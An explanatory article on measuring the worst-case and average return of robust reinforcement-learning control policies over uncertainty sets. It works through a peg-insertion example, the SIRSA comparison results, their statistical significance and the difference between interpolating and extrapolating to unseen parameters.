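# Measuring the worst-case and average return of robust control policies on unseen parameters

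## What does it mean to test a control policy on an uncertainty set?

A control policy is a rule that picks a machine's next action from its current sensor readings. Engineers can write the rule by hand or obtain it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the rule to increase the total reward. Trial and error on a real machine is slow and can break things, so training commonly happens in a simulator. A simulator of a robot arm needs values for the arm's mass, the friction in its joints and the size of the part in its gripper, and the real arm will have somewhat different values. A policy is robust if it still works despite such differences. Engineers can test this by running the policy under many of the values the real machine might have, then reporting its performance in the worst of the possible cases and its average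 performance across them.

### A peg of unknown size

Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, built a simulated task that contains all the parts of the problem. A seven-jointed robot arm has to push a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box has a small hole that fits only the smaller pegs, while the farther box has a hole that fits every peg. An attempt lasts 50 time steps, which is only long enough to try one box. The policy receives the joint angles, the joint velocities, and the position and orientation of the arm's tip. It does not receive the peg's size and cannot discover it by moving the arm in free space.

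At each step the reward is 1 if the peg sits in a box and 0 otherwise. One run of the policy from the first step to the last is a rollout, and the sum of the rewards along the way is its return. A peg that goes in after 15 steps and stays there earns 35. (Many papers discount, which means multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ just below 1, so that the sum stays finite in tasks without an end. In a task of fixed length the plain sum will do.)

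Versions of the task differ in the size of the peg, which ranges from 0.0125 to 0.0225 in the simulator's units, and in a factor from 0.5 to 1.5 that scales how far the arm moves on each command. These two values form the context, a vector c that specifies one version of the environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalizes this as a contextual Markov decision process, a family of control problems in which c determines the starting conditions, the dynamics and the rewards. The context may change between episodes but not within one.

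The return of a single rollout can be random even when the context c is fixed. In another task that Xie and colleagues used, one leg of a small four-legged robot drops commands with some probability. The context includes that probability but not the steps at which the leg fails, which differ from one rollout to the next. The average return over this randomness, for a fixed c, is the expected return, written J(c).

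### The worst case and the average

An uncertainty set, written Ξ, contains the contexts that the tester considers possible. Xie and colleagues describe each set by a centre μ and a width σ. For a single parameter, the set is the interval from μ − σ to μ + σ. For several parameters, they use a ball in the ℓ1 distance, which contains every context whose absolute deviations from the centre add up to at most σ. Unlike a box-shaped set, this ball excludes contexts where two parameters are both at their extremes, and a policy's worst context may well be one of those.

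The centre of the uncertainty set is a best guess, and the width is how far off that guess might be. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) similarly defines its set as everything within a given radius of a nominal model, but the set contains transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to the next) instead of physical parameters. If the radius is zero, the problem becomes the ordinary one with a single known model. The radius can also be based on data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) suggests adjusting it for each transition according to how many times that transition has been observed.

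Given a policy and a set, the two quantities of interest are

true worst case = min J(c), over all c in Ξ

average over the set = mean of J(c), with c uniformly distributed on Ξ

An invented example shows how much worst-case and average return can differ. Suppose the near hole takes pegs up to size 0.0205 and the arm's scaling factor is fixed. Policy N always goes to the near box, arrives after 15 steps, and earns 35 if the peg fits and 0 if it does not. Policy F always goes to the far box, needs 30 steps, and earns 20 whatever the peg's size.

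| Peg sizes in the set | N, worst case | N, average | F, worst case | F, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 to 0.0225 (centre 0.0175, width 0.0050) | 0 | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.0125 to 0.0175 (centre 0.0150, width 0.0025) | 35 | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.0185 to 0.0225 (centre 0.0205, width 0.0020) | 0 | 17.5 | 20 | 20 |

Over the full range of peg sizes, N has a higher average return but a far lower worst-case return. It is better on both measures with small pegs and worse on both with large ones. Average and worst-case return therefore depend on the uncertainty set as well as the policy, and changing the set's centre or width can reverse a ranking.

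Whether a designer should use average or worst-case return depends on how serious a failure would be. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) ties the choice to how critical the application is, with options ranging from expected performance over the uncertainty set to performance in the worst configuration. A factory that loses a few seconds whenever a peg jams can use N, but it should use F if a jammed peg would wreck the arm.

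The average requires a distribution over contexts. The uniform distribution is a conventional choice, but if a workshop's pegs cluster around the nominal size, it gives unusual sizes too much weight. The worst case doesn't require a distribution, but it can depend entirely on where the tester placed the boundary of the set. In the example, ending the range at 0.0205 would raise N's worst case from 0 to 35.

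Panaganti and Kalathil give a formal argument against relying on nominal performance alone. They show that the worst-case return of a policy optimised for the nominal model can be as bad as that of a policy that acts at random. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022) train for the worst case but also report the average return, because it matters in practice too.

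### Training for one figure or the other

A tester can compute the worst-case and average return of any policy, however it was trained. Training methods differ in which of the two they optimize, and this difference explains much of the pattern in test results.

The most common method is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws a parameter vector from a chosen distribution at the start of each episode and holds it fixed until the episode ends (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026, *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*). The learning algorithm improves the average return over the sampled parameters. *GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a drone that balances a pole. One was trained on fixed parameters, and the other in a simulator that rescaled mass, inertia and motor response times by factors between 0.9 and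 1.1 every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised parameters, the first averaged about 440 and the second about 643. The spreads were wide (±176 and ±232), and the averages don't show how badly each policy did in its worst episodes.

Domain randomisation makes a policy more cautious as the parameter range widens, because a policy that has to cope with very different dynamics tends towards actions that are safe under all of them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such a policy may behave conservatively even on the nominal robot. The method guarantees nothing outside the range.

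Worst-case training, also called max-min training, looks for the policy that maximizes the minimum of J(c) over the set instead of the average. The context that gives this minimum moves whenever the policy changes, so Tanabe and colleagues keep several candidate contexts, five in their standard version. Each update improves the policy on the candidate that currently looks worst and shifts that candidate in the direction that lowers the return further. The algorithm replaces a candidate with a new random draw if it gets too close to another candidate or is rarely the worst.

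One study compared max-min training with domain randomisation on 19 simulated tasks, training each method ten times per task and estimating the average and worst-case return from evenly spaced parameter values. In a task with a four-legged walker (Ant 2), domain randomisation reached an average return of about 6,320 and a worst case of 1,640, while max-min training reached 5,440 and 4,130. Max-min training's average was about a seventh lower and its worst case two and a half times as high, which is roughly the trade-off one would expect.

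Training for the worst case does not always produce a better worst case than domain randomisation. On one version of a hopping robot (Small Hopper 1), domain randomisation had both the higher average return and the higher worst-case return (3,420 against 2,880). Tanabe and colleagues suspect the reason is that optimising a minimum is less stable than optimising a mean. Whatever the reason, a policy's worst case has to be measured, even if the policy was trained to maximise it. Other objectives fall between the mean and the minimum, such as the conditional value-at-risk that Xie and colleagues use, which averages over only the worst fraction of cases.

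### Parameters that stay fixed and parameters that change

So far, we have assumed that the context stays fixed for the whole rollout. Tanabe and colleagues call this the stationary uncertainty model and give two examples. In the first, mass-produced robot arms differ slightly because of manufacturing errors, but each arm keeps its own parameters. In the second, a single arm ages too slowly for its parameters to change noticeably within one episode.

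The alternative is a time-varying model, in which an imagined opponent, often called Nature, may pick new parameters from the set at every step. The opponent can also keep the parameters fixed, so the worst case against it is never better than the worst case over fixed contexts, and it can be much worse. For example, if an arm has an uncertain but fixed mass, the policy faces either the difficulty of a heavy arm or that of a light one. An opponent could make the arm heavy whenever it has to speed up and light whenever it needs a gentle push.

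For problems with finitely many states and actions, Grand-Clément shows exactly how much power the opponent gains by changing its choice over time. Suppose the opponent sees each state and action before choosing, and the policy reacts only to the current state. The policy's worst case is then the same as if the opponent made one fixed choice from a larger set, called the rectangular extension, in which the transition probabilities for each state and action vary independently of all the others. If the original set is already rectangular, the fixed and changing models give the same worst case. Sets built from physical parameters usually aren't rectangular, because a single mass or friction coefficient affects the dynamics in every state.

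A policy can also learn about parameters that stay fixed. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a hidden switch decides which of two actions leads to a good state, worth 1, and which to a bad state, worth 0. The best policy without memory tosses a coin every time. A policy with memory can toss a coin once, see which state it reaches, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case return is about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. If an opponent could reset the switch before every move, memory would give no advantage. Similarly, a few movements of the arm with the peg are enough to work out its scaling factor, but not the size of the peg.

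Training a policy against an opponent that doesn't exist can worsen its performance. Tanabe and colleagues compared a version of their own method with one that trains for the worst parameters at each time step, both built on the same underlying learning algorithm. On a simulated running robot (HalfCheetah 1), the worst-case return over fixed parameters was about 2,240 for their method and −130 for the other. They attributed the gap to excessive caution.

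The following sections examine a test that uses fixed contexts. This suits the many applications in which the real machine differs from the simulator in some unknown but constant way. It does not cover a robot that picks up a load halfway through its task. Xie and colleagues tested changes of this kind in a separate experiment, where they redrew the context at random every 50 steps of a 500-step run, with no opponent choosing it.

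### Why the worst case has to be searched for by simulation

For a small problem with a known table of transition probabilities, J(c) can be calculated with matrix algebra, which gives the expected return from every state. A robot arm controlled by a neural network has no such table. Its states are continuous, and the outcome depends on contact. Yonezawa and colleagues describe the same problem in car powertrains, where play between the gears (backlash) makes the parts switch between touching and not touching, so the dynamics change abruptly. Classical robust control can guarantee performance under uncertainty, but only when the uncertainty has the mathematical form its design methods require. Backlash combined with several varying parameters is hard to express in that form without a very cautious design.

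Testing a policy at a context c means setting the simulator to c, running the policy and recording the return. Each run gives one random sample of the return at c, so estimating the expected return J(c) takes repeated runs. Running many simulators in parallel saves time, but each one is still set to a single context.

There is also no general shortcut to the minimum. Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly. The proof works even in a problem with a single available action, where finding the worst transition probabilities is already as hard as finding a round trip through a network that visits every node exactly once. That result concerns general sets of transition probabilities. With one or two physical parameters, the main obstacle is probably the shape of J. It can have several separate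 low points, so a search that moves downhill may stop at the wrong one, and it can drop suddenly. In the invented example, N earns 35 with a peg of 0.0205 and nothing with a slightly wider peg. A good result at one size doesn't guarantee a good result at a nearby size unless the tester knows something about how J behaves in between.

A tester can't run the policy on every peg size between 0.0125 and 0.0225, because there are infinitely many. Testers commonly draw K contexts at random from the set, run the policy once in each, and use the lowest and the mean of the K returns to estimate the true worst case and average.

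## How does the sampled test work, and what did it show when it was used?

Xie and colleagues used this kind of sampling to compare several ways of training a policy on four simulated tasks. They wanted a policy that works on uncertainty sets nobody had specified during training, so they tested each policy on 20 sets instead of one.

### The procedure

1. Pick 20 contexts that did not occur in training and build an uncertainty set around each one.
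2. Draw K = 50 contexts from each set, with every context in the set equally likely.
3. Set the simulator to each of the 50 contexts in turn and run the policy once.
4. Record the lowest of the 50 returns (the sampled minimum) and their mean (the sampled mean).
5. Average the 20 sampled minima, then average the 20 sampled means. This gives two numbers for the policy.
6. Do the same for ten policies that the same method produced from different random seeds. Report the mean of the ten results and its standard error.

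Step 5 is the natural reading of the results table, but Xie and colleagues do not explain how they combined the 20 sets. They also do not give the widths of the test sets, so anyone repeating the test has to choose them. Wider sets will generally produce lower minima.

The standard error in step 6 is the standard deviation of the ten policies' figures divided by √10. It estimates how much the ten-policy mean would vary if someone trained ten new policies. Testing one policy takes 20 × 50 = 1,000 rollouts. A rollout in the running-robot task lasts 500 steps, so testing a policy there takes half a million simulated steps, compared with three million for training.

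Policy N from the invented peg example shows what steps 3 and 4 produce. If peg sizes range from 0.0125 to 0.0225, about 40 of the 50 sampled pegs will fit the near hole and give a return of 35 each, and the rest will give 0. The sampled minimum is then 0 and the sampled mean is about 28, both consistent with the true values.

The averaging in step 5 can hide failures. Suppose 12 of the 20 sets contain only pegs that fit the near hole, while the other 8 also contain larger ones. N's sampled minimum is 35 in each of the 12 sets and 0 in each of the other 8, if every sample from those 8 includes a large peg. The average is 21. Policy F, which always uses the far box, gets 20 in every set. N therefore scores higher in the worst-case column even though it can fail completely in 8 of the 20 sets. The single worst of the 1,000 returns may be far lower than the reported average.

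### What the policy knows during the test

During training, every method may use the true context of each training environment. At test time, a policy can use the centre and width of the uncertainty set, but not the particular context drawn from it. The policy gets no practice run, so it can learn more about the context only from the states and rewards it observes during the scored rollout.

In the main test, the set always contains the true context. Xie and colleagues ran separate experiments with misleading sets, the largest possible set, and contexts that change during a rollout.

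### The tasks and the methods

The table lists the tasks with the full range of each uncertain parameter. The mass ranges include negative numbers, so the values are presumably deviations from a standard mass.

| Task | Goal | Uncertain parameters | Training contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Steer a particle around a circular obstacle | Obstacle size, 0.025 to 0.075; forward speed, 0.06 to 0.1 | 60 |
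| Minitaur | Walk forward quickly on four legs | Torso mass and leg mass, each −0.2 to 0.2; probability that one leg drops a command, 0 to 1 | 800 |
| Half-cheetah | Run forward quickly | Torso mass, −0.5 to 0.5; joint friction, 0.1 to 0.9; probability that one of six joints drops a command, 0 to 1 | 800 |
| Peg insertion | Put a peg into one of two boxes | Scaling of the arm's movements, 0.5 to 1.5; peg size, 0.0125 to 0.0225 | 800 |

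In the point mass task, the particle earns a reward of 1 per step, minus 1 if it is on the obstacle and minus a penalty that grows with its distance from the centre line. The best path therefore turns tightly and just misses the obstacle. The walking and running tasks reward forward speed, with a small deduction for jerky movements in minitaur and for large torques in half-cheetah.

Xie and colleagues propose SIRSA (System Identification and Risk-Sensitive Adaptation). Four neural networks estimate the context from the robot's recent movements, and the mean and spread of their estimates become the centre and width of an updated uncertainty set. The policy takes this set as an input, and training maximises the policy's conditional value-at-risk for the worst fraction α of the set.

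They compared it with six rivals:

- System ID updates the set in the same way but trains for the average return.
- Ensemble draws five contexts from the initial set and mixes the actions that a policy would choose in each.
- EPOpt trains on the worst fraction α of runs from the whole parameter range.
- WCPG also trains for the worst fraction α, but calculates it by assuming that returns follow a bell curve.
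- Set-EPOpt and Set-WCPG are versions that Xie and colleagues built themselves. They take the uncertainty set as an input, which the originals do not.

An eighth policy, the oracle, receives the true context. It gives an idea of what a policy could achieve if nothing were uncertain.

A small preliminary experiment suggests that the sampled minimum can reveal expected differences between methods. Xie and colleagues made one parameter of the point mass task uncertain at a time. A policy can infer the particle's speed from a single step, but it can't infer the obstacle's size unless the particle hits it. With the speed uncertain, System ID had a higher sampled minimum than Set-EPOpt (37.9 against 37.3) because it adapted while Set-EPOpt stayed cautious. With the obstacle size uncertain, Set-EPOpt had the higher minimum (39.4 against 37.7).

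### The results

Higher figures are better, and each ± is one standard error.

| Method | Half-cheetah, minimum | Half-cheetah, mean | Peg insertion, minimum | Peg insertion, mean | Minitaur, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 3,988 ± 75 | 4,714 ± 38 | 45.2 ± 3.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 178.0 ± 7.1 |
| System ID | 3,774 ± 318 | 4,393 ± 260 | 73.7 ± 4.3 | 101.3 ± 4.0 | 174.0 ± 10.8 |
| EPOpt | 2,272 ± 218 | 2,717 ± 324 | 43.2 ± 5.4 | 75.1 ± 8.2 | 172.2 ± 7.3 |
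| Set-EPOpt | 3,806 ± 224 | 4,477 ± 231 | 70.6 ± 3.6 | 96.9 ± 2.7 | 183.1 ± 7.5 |
| WCPG | 3,747 ± 229 | 4,305 ± 314 | 33.8 ± 7.2 | 63.2 ± 6.9 | 165.5 ± 17.7 |
| Set-WCPG | 3,871 ± 207 | 4,433 ± 253 | 68.3 ± 4.6 | 92.0 ± 4.4 | 174.5 ± 10.0 |
| SIRSA | 4,146 ± 112 | 4,872 ± 74 | 83.4 ± 4.5 | 109.5 ± 2.6 | 187.8 ± 7.6 |
| Oracle | 4,246 ± 59 | 4,851 ± 38 | 78.2 ± 3.6 | 122.0 ± 1.5 | 172.2 ± 4.1 |

The peg insertion columns look odd because the oracle's mean return is 122, while 50 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step should give no more than 50. Presumably Xie and colleagues used longer episodes or a different reward, but they don't explain which. The returns can't be the number of steps that the peg spent in a box, though they can still be used to rank the methods if all of them were on the same scale.

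Peg insertion also shows why it helps to report the minimum. Ensemble and Set-EPOpt have similar means, 92.9 and 96.9, but Ensemble's sampled minimum is much lower, at 45.2 compared with 70.6.

Giving a policy the set it faces made a large difference. Set-EPOpt's sampled minimum is far above EPOpt's in half-cheetah and peg insertion, and Set-WCPG's is about twice WCPG's in peg insertion. Xie and colleagues argue that a policy without this information is too cautious because it has to handle the entire parameter range. In half-cheetah, however, the set barely helped WCPG (3,747 without it, 3,871 with it).

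Excluding the oracle, SIRSA has the highest sampled minimum of the seven methods in all four tasks. Its lead is small in point mass, where it scores 37.9 and System ID scores 37.6.

### How large are the differences?

A gap between two methods can be judged by dividing it by the combined standard error, √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the methods' standard errors. This assumes that the two results are independent. With ten policies per method, a gap must be at least about 2.1 combined standard errors to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The table applies this test to several pairs of sampled minima.

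| Task | Pair | Gap | Combined standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | SIRSA over System ID | 372 | 337 | 1.1 |
| Half-cheetah | SIRSA over Ensemble | 158 | 135 | 1.2 |
| Half-cheetah | Set-EPOpt over EPOpt | 1,534 | 313 | 4.9 |
| Peg insertion | SIRSA over System ID | 9.7 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Peg insertion | SIRSA over Set-EPOpt | 12.8 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Peg insertion | SIRSA over Ensemble | 38.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
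| Minitaur | SIRSA over Set-EPOpt | 4.7 | 10.7 | 0.4 |
| Minitaur | SIRSA over oracle | 15.6 | 8.6 | 1.8 |

There is good evidence that knowing the set helps, but SIRSA's lead over its closest rival isn't clear in any of these three tasks. Two equally good methods would differ by at least 1.1 standard errors more than a quarter of the time. In half-cheetah, most of the uncertainty comes from System ID, whose standard error of 318 implies a standard deviation of about 1,000 between individual policies, so training it once could easily give a policy much better or worse than the average.

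Xie and colleagues use a looser standard, printing in bold the highest results that are more than one standard error above the others. In peg insertion, only SIRSA's minimum is bold, and the bottom of its range (78.9) is less than a point above the top of System ID's (78.0). In half-cheetah, they mark both SIRSA and Ensemble as best, but not System ID or Set-WCPG, whose ranges also overlap with SIRSA's. In minitaur, every method's minimum is bold except the oracle's, which they leave out of the comparison, and they describe the methods as similarly strong.

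In minitaur, the oracle's sampled minimum is 172.2, lower than that of five of the seven methods and level with a sixth. This is surprising because knowing the true context can't hurt an ideal policy, which could ignore it. A gap of 1.8 standard errors could be chance. The oracle is also a trained policy like the others, and Xie and colleagues found training somewhat unstable in this task. If the oracle walks faster but falls more often, that could explain only part of the result, because it would lower the minimum of single rollouts without lowering the average, and the oracle's mean is also lower (208.0 against 214.3 for SIRSA).

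The oracle is not a reliable upper limit. In peg insertion, its mean is 4.2 standard errors above SIRSA's, as expected from a policy that knows the peg's size, but its sampled minimum is slightly below SIRSA's.

### The choice of α

Five of the methods have a setting, α, for the fraction of bad cases they train on. Xie and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for each method and reported the best-performing value in the paper's main table. For SIRSA, that was 0.5 in point mass and peg insertion, and 1 in minitaur and half-cheetah. The table gives SIRSA's sampled minimum for every setting, with System ID for comparison.

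| Setting | Point mass | Minitaur | Half-cheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRSA, α = 0.25 | 37.9 ± 0.2 | 169.1 ± 9.0 | 3,742 ± 209 | 81.1 ± 3.3 |
| SIRSA, α = 0.5 | 37.9 ± 0.2 | 167.1 ± 9.3 | 4,126 ± 72 | 83.4 ± 4.5 |
| SIRSA, α = 0.75 | 37.5 ± 0.2 | 149.6 ± 11.5 | 3,583 ± 298 | 76.2 ± 4.4 |
| SIRSA, α = 1 | 37.4 ± 0.3 | 187.8 ± 7.6 | 4,146 ± 112 | 73.5 ± 4.7 |
| System ID | 37.6 ± 0.3 | 174.0 ± 10.8 | 3,774 ± 318 | 73.7 ± 4.3 |

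At α = 1, the "worst fraction" is the whole set, so SIRSA trains for the average return, as System ID does. Xie and colleagues say the two share all other implementation details, so the last two rows should describe nearly the same method. Their sampled minima agree closely in point mass and peg insertion, and differ by 1.0 standard error in minitaur and 1.1 in half-cheetah. The two programs may still calculate the average differently, but chance alone could explain gaps of this size.

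SIRSA's half-cheetah and minitaur results in the main table therefore come from a policy trained for the average, so its lead there can't be due to training on bad cases. In half-cheetah, α = 0.5 does about equally well (4,126), but α = 0.75, which lies between two good settings, does worst of all. That looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of α. The evidence that training on bad cases helps comes mostly from peg insertion, where α = 0.5 beats α = 1 by 9.9 points, or 1.5 standard errors.

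Reporting the best of four settings also raises the expected score. If all four were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would exceed the true value by about one standard error on average. The scores for System ID and Ensemble involved no such choice. A designer who fixed α = 0.5 in advance would still have got the highest sampled minimum in three tasks, with the other methods at their best settings. In minitaur, the result would have been the second-lowest.

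The choice of α seems to have depended on the minimum. In peg insertion, the main table reports EPOpt with α = 0.75, which gave a minimum of 43.2 and a mean of 75.1. With α = 1, the minimum was 41.3 and the mean was 93.7. Choosing α = 0.75 therefore raised EPOpt's reported minimum by a quarter of a standard error and lowered its reported mean by 18.6 points.

For EPOpt and Set-EPOpt, focusing more on bad cases often made the policy worse. Set-EPOpt's sampled minimum in half-cheetah fell from 3,811 at α = 1 to 2,148 at α = 0.25. In peg insertion, EPOpt with α = 0.25 scored zero on both measures. One likely reason is that almost all of its worst runs were failures, which contain no reward to learn from. These versions also pick their training data from stored runs, and the runs with the lowest returns may come from an early, poorly trained policy rather than a difficult context.

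### Training samples and test samples

Two separate samples in the paper have size 50. A finished policy is tested on K = 50 contexts drawn from each set. During training, SIRSA draws N = 50 contexts to estimate its objective. It ranks them by predicted return and averages the lowest αN returns, rounding αN down, so it averages 12 returns when α = 0.25 and 25 when α = 0.5.

Xie and colleagues trained SIRSA on peg insertion with N = 25, 50, 100 and 200 samples and found no significant benefit beyond 50. This result is about the quality of the trained policy. It doesn't show that 50 test contexts are enough to find the policy's worst case, because they used K = 50 in all their experiments. Adding test contexts can only lower the sampled minimum or leave it unchanged, whereas training with a larger N produces a different policy, which may score higher.

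### Related tests in later papers

Reporting both the sampled minimum and mean over many sets does not seem to have become standard. Later papers often report an average and some measure of bad cases, but they choose the cases differently, so their figures are not comparable with those above.

*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) reports average return and conditional value-at-risk over ten training runs. On a half-cheetah task with varying mass, its method scored over 9 per cent higher than ordinary average-return training in the bad cases, and had an average return about 10 per cent higher than a robust rival's. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) reports the same two measures. In a simulated landing task with varying engine strength, its method scored over 40 per cent higher than average-return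 training in the bad cases. Both papers use levels such as 0.9, presumably to mean the worst tenth of cases, whereas α = 0.9 in Xie and colleagues' notation would mean the worst nine tenths. With 50 rollouts, the score for the worst tenth is the mean of the five lowest returns, which depends less on a single unlucky run than the minimum does.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) replaces random sampling with a sweep over a predefined range of masses and friction values, and reports the average return. To measure the worst case, it freezes the finished policy and trains a new opponent to disturb it, repeating this for five seeds.

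Other work follows the test of Tanabe and colleagues, which uses one fixed set per task. In the Ant 2 task, *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* varies the torso mass from 0.1 to 3.0 and the mass of one leg from 0.01 to 3.0. The standard values are 0.33 and 0.04, close to a corner of the set, so most test contexts are heavier than the standard robot. Xie and colleagues instead put the best guess at the centre of their set.

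*GRAM* (Queeney, Cai et al., 2024) addresses a similar problem with a four-legged robot, where the context is available in training but hidden afterwards. The policy receives no uncertainty set and estimates the context from recent states and actions. If several estimates disagree strongly, it shifts towards a cautious way of moving that it learned while an opponent pushed the robot.

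## What does it matter that the test parameters are unseen?

Xie and colleagues centred their test sets on contexts that did not occur in training. This condition alone is easy to meet because peg size is continuous, so a peg of 0.0173 counts as new even if the policy trained on pegs of 0.0172 and 0.0174. A score on unseen parameters is informative only if the reader knows where the test values lie relative to the training values.

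### Between the training contexts or beyond them

A test context is a case of interpolation if its parameter values lie within the ranges used in training, and of extrapolation if at least one lies outside. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds combinatorial interpolation, where the policy has met each value but not the combination. In its example, a policy trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Friction of 0.5 with gravity of 0.5 is then a new combination of familiar values. Friction of 0.2 is extrapolation. (The survey also describes the new combinations as the convex hull of the training contexts, the area covered by straight lines between them. Here that area is a triangle that leaves out friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5, so the two descriptions disagree.)

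Xie and colleagues do not say how they chose their test centres, but they give a single range for each parameter, so the centres probably lie inside the training range. In three of the four tasks, the 800 training contexts came from 80 uncertainty sets with ten contexts each. As a rough estimate, suppose each set spans a tenth of each parameter's range and the centres are spread evenly. In peg insertion, which has two parameters, a new test set would overlap about six training sets and contain about 16 training contexts. With three parameters, it would overlap about one set and contain about one context. In point mass, where training used only 20 sets of three contexts, both figures would be between one and two.

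This test can expose a policy that has memorised good behaviour for its training contexts. Several of the policies also take the set's centre and width as inputs, so testing them with a new centre checks whether they respond sensibly to inputs they haven't met. The test can't show how a policy copes with a heavier torso than any in training, or with a sloping floor if the floor was always level in training. The survey, discussing randomly generated environments, calls testing on held-out samples from the training distribution a weak test of generalisation. It still recommends this as the standard test in reinforcement learning, because the previous standard was to test a policy in the same environment it trained in.

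To judge how new the test contexts are, a reader needs:

- the training range of each parameter and the number of training contexts
- the rule for choosing test centres
- the width and shape of the test sets
- what the tester did at the edges of the range.

The edges of a test set matter because they can fall outside the training range even if its centre doesn't. A set of pegs centred on 0.0220 that extends 0.0010 either side includes pegs of 0.0230, larger than any in training, unless the tester cuts it off at 0.0225. Reporting the distance from each test centre to the nearest training context would also help.

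In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explicitly distinguish interpolation from extrapolation. They draw 20 contexts for training, 20 for interpolation and 20 for extrapolation, with no context in more than one group. They give the ranges for each group, run the policy ten times in every context and report a separate average for each group.

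### What happens outside the training range

*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer et al., 2022) introduced CARL, a library of standard control tasks with adjustable physical parameters. In one experiment, policies had to balance poles of different lengths on a cart, with different intervals between control updates. Policies trained with both parameters varying freely did fairly well inside the training range and in fairly large areas beyond it. They performed worst when long update intervals coincided with extreme pole lengths. Policies trained on only a restricted set of combinations did not handle new combinations reliably, whether or not they received the parameter values as input.

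Combinations of parameter values were also the main problem in a more recent experiment. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests policies on a 15 × 15 grid that scales two physical parameters from 0.1 to 4.5 times their default values, whereas training scaled them to at most 3.0 times. On most tasks, its method kept a high return when only one parameter exceeded the training maximum, but the return dropped sharply when both did. If the grid is evenly spaced, both parameters exceed the maximum in only 25 of the 225 cells, so an average over the whole grid could hide much of the drop.

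However, distance from the training range is a poor guide to difficulty. When Benjamins and colleagues trained a policy to swing up a pendulum at its default settings and then changed the maximum speed, the policy did badly below 0.7 times the default, but the task became abruptly easier above that point. In another test with the pole and cart, policies without access to the context did much better when gravity and pole length varied together. The researchers suspect the two effects cancelled out, in which case a context with two extreme values could be easier than one with a single extreme value.

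Interpolation can fail too. Benad and colleagues study tasks where a hidden switch reverses the effect of the motor commands. A policy that has learned both settings can't rely on averaging its two behaviours, because the average may be useless in either. Their method infers the setting from recent movements, and it beat domain randomisation by 58.1 per cent on average on held-out contexts. In peg insertion, the right behaviour also changes abruptly, at the largest peg that fits the near hole. By contrast, *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) covers tasks whose dynamics and rewards change smoothly. It generates training data for neighbouring contexts using a linear approximation around one training context, which would be inaccurate near an abrupt change.

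A low return in a new context may only mean that the context is hard. With a weak enough motor, even the best policy will fail. Benjamins and colleagues therefore define an optimality gap, the average difference between the best achievable return and the policy's return. They estimate the best return by training a specialist policy for each context. In the pole-balancing task, the specialists scored at least 30 points higher than a general policy trained on 64 pole lengths, and the general policy completed about 40 per cent fewer episodes. The general policy had trained on these same contexts, so unseen parameters did not cause the gap.

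The broadest recent comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covers 273 test conditions, including changes to sensor readings and commands as well as physical parameters. Robust methods beat standard ones on average, but both deteriorated markedly as the changes grew. The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

### The width of the set

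Widening an uncertainty set around the same centre can't raise a policy's true worst-case return, because the wider set still contains the old worst context. In the peg example, the worst-case return of policy N, which always uses the near box, drops from 35 to 0 once the width around a centre of 0.0175 exceeds 0.0030. If two papers report minima over sets of different widths, one minimum may be higher only because its set is narrower.

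This rule assumes that the policy behaves the same way whatever the set, which isn't true of a policy that takes the set as an input. For example, a policy might go to the near box if at least 90 per cent of the pegs in its set would fit there. Given the range 0.0165 to 0.0207, it goes to the near box and has a worst case of 0. Given the full range of 0.0125 to 0.0225, it is more cautious and goes to the far box, which raises its worst case to 20.

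A single width therefore gives an incomplete picture. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2004), in *Fast Construction of Robustness Degradation Function*, describe a control system with a curve instead. They choose a requirement, such as stability, and calculate for each radius r

P(r) = volume of the part of the set that meets the requirement / volume of the whole set.

For policy N, the requirement could be that the peg ends up in a box. With the centre at 0.0175, P is 1 up to a width of 0.0030, then falls to 0.875 at 0.0040 and 0.8 at 0.0050. Both the curve and the worst case show where failures start, but only the curve shows how quickly they accumulate.

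*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (Chen, Zhou and Aravena, 2006) gives an example where the two measures rank controllers differently. It compares two controllers for a simple system with two uncertain parameters. The system is stable for every parameter value in the set up to a radius of 49.6 with controller A and 46.4 with controller B, so A looks more robust. The paper's formulas give the following shares of stable systems at larger radii.

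| Radius | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 60 | 84.1% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 56.4% | 75.5% |

Beyond a radius of about 51, B is stable in more cases than A. The better choice depends on how far the real system might be from the best guess, which the designer may not know.

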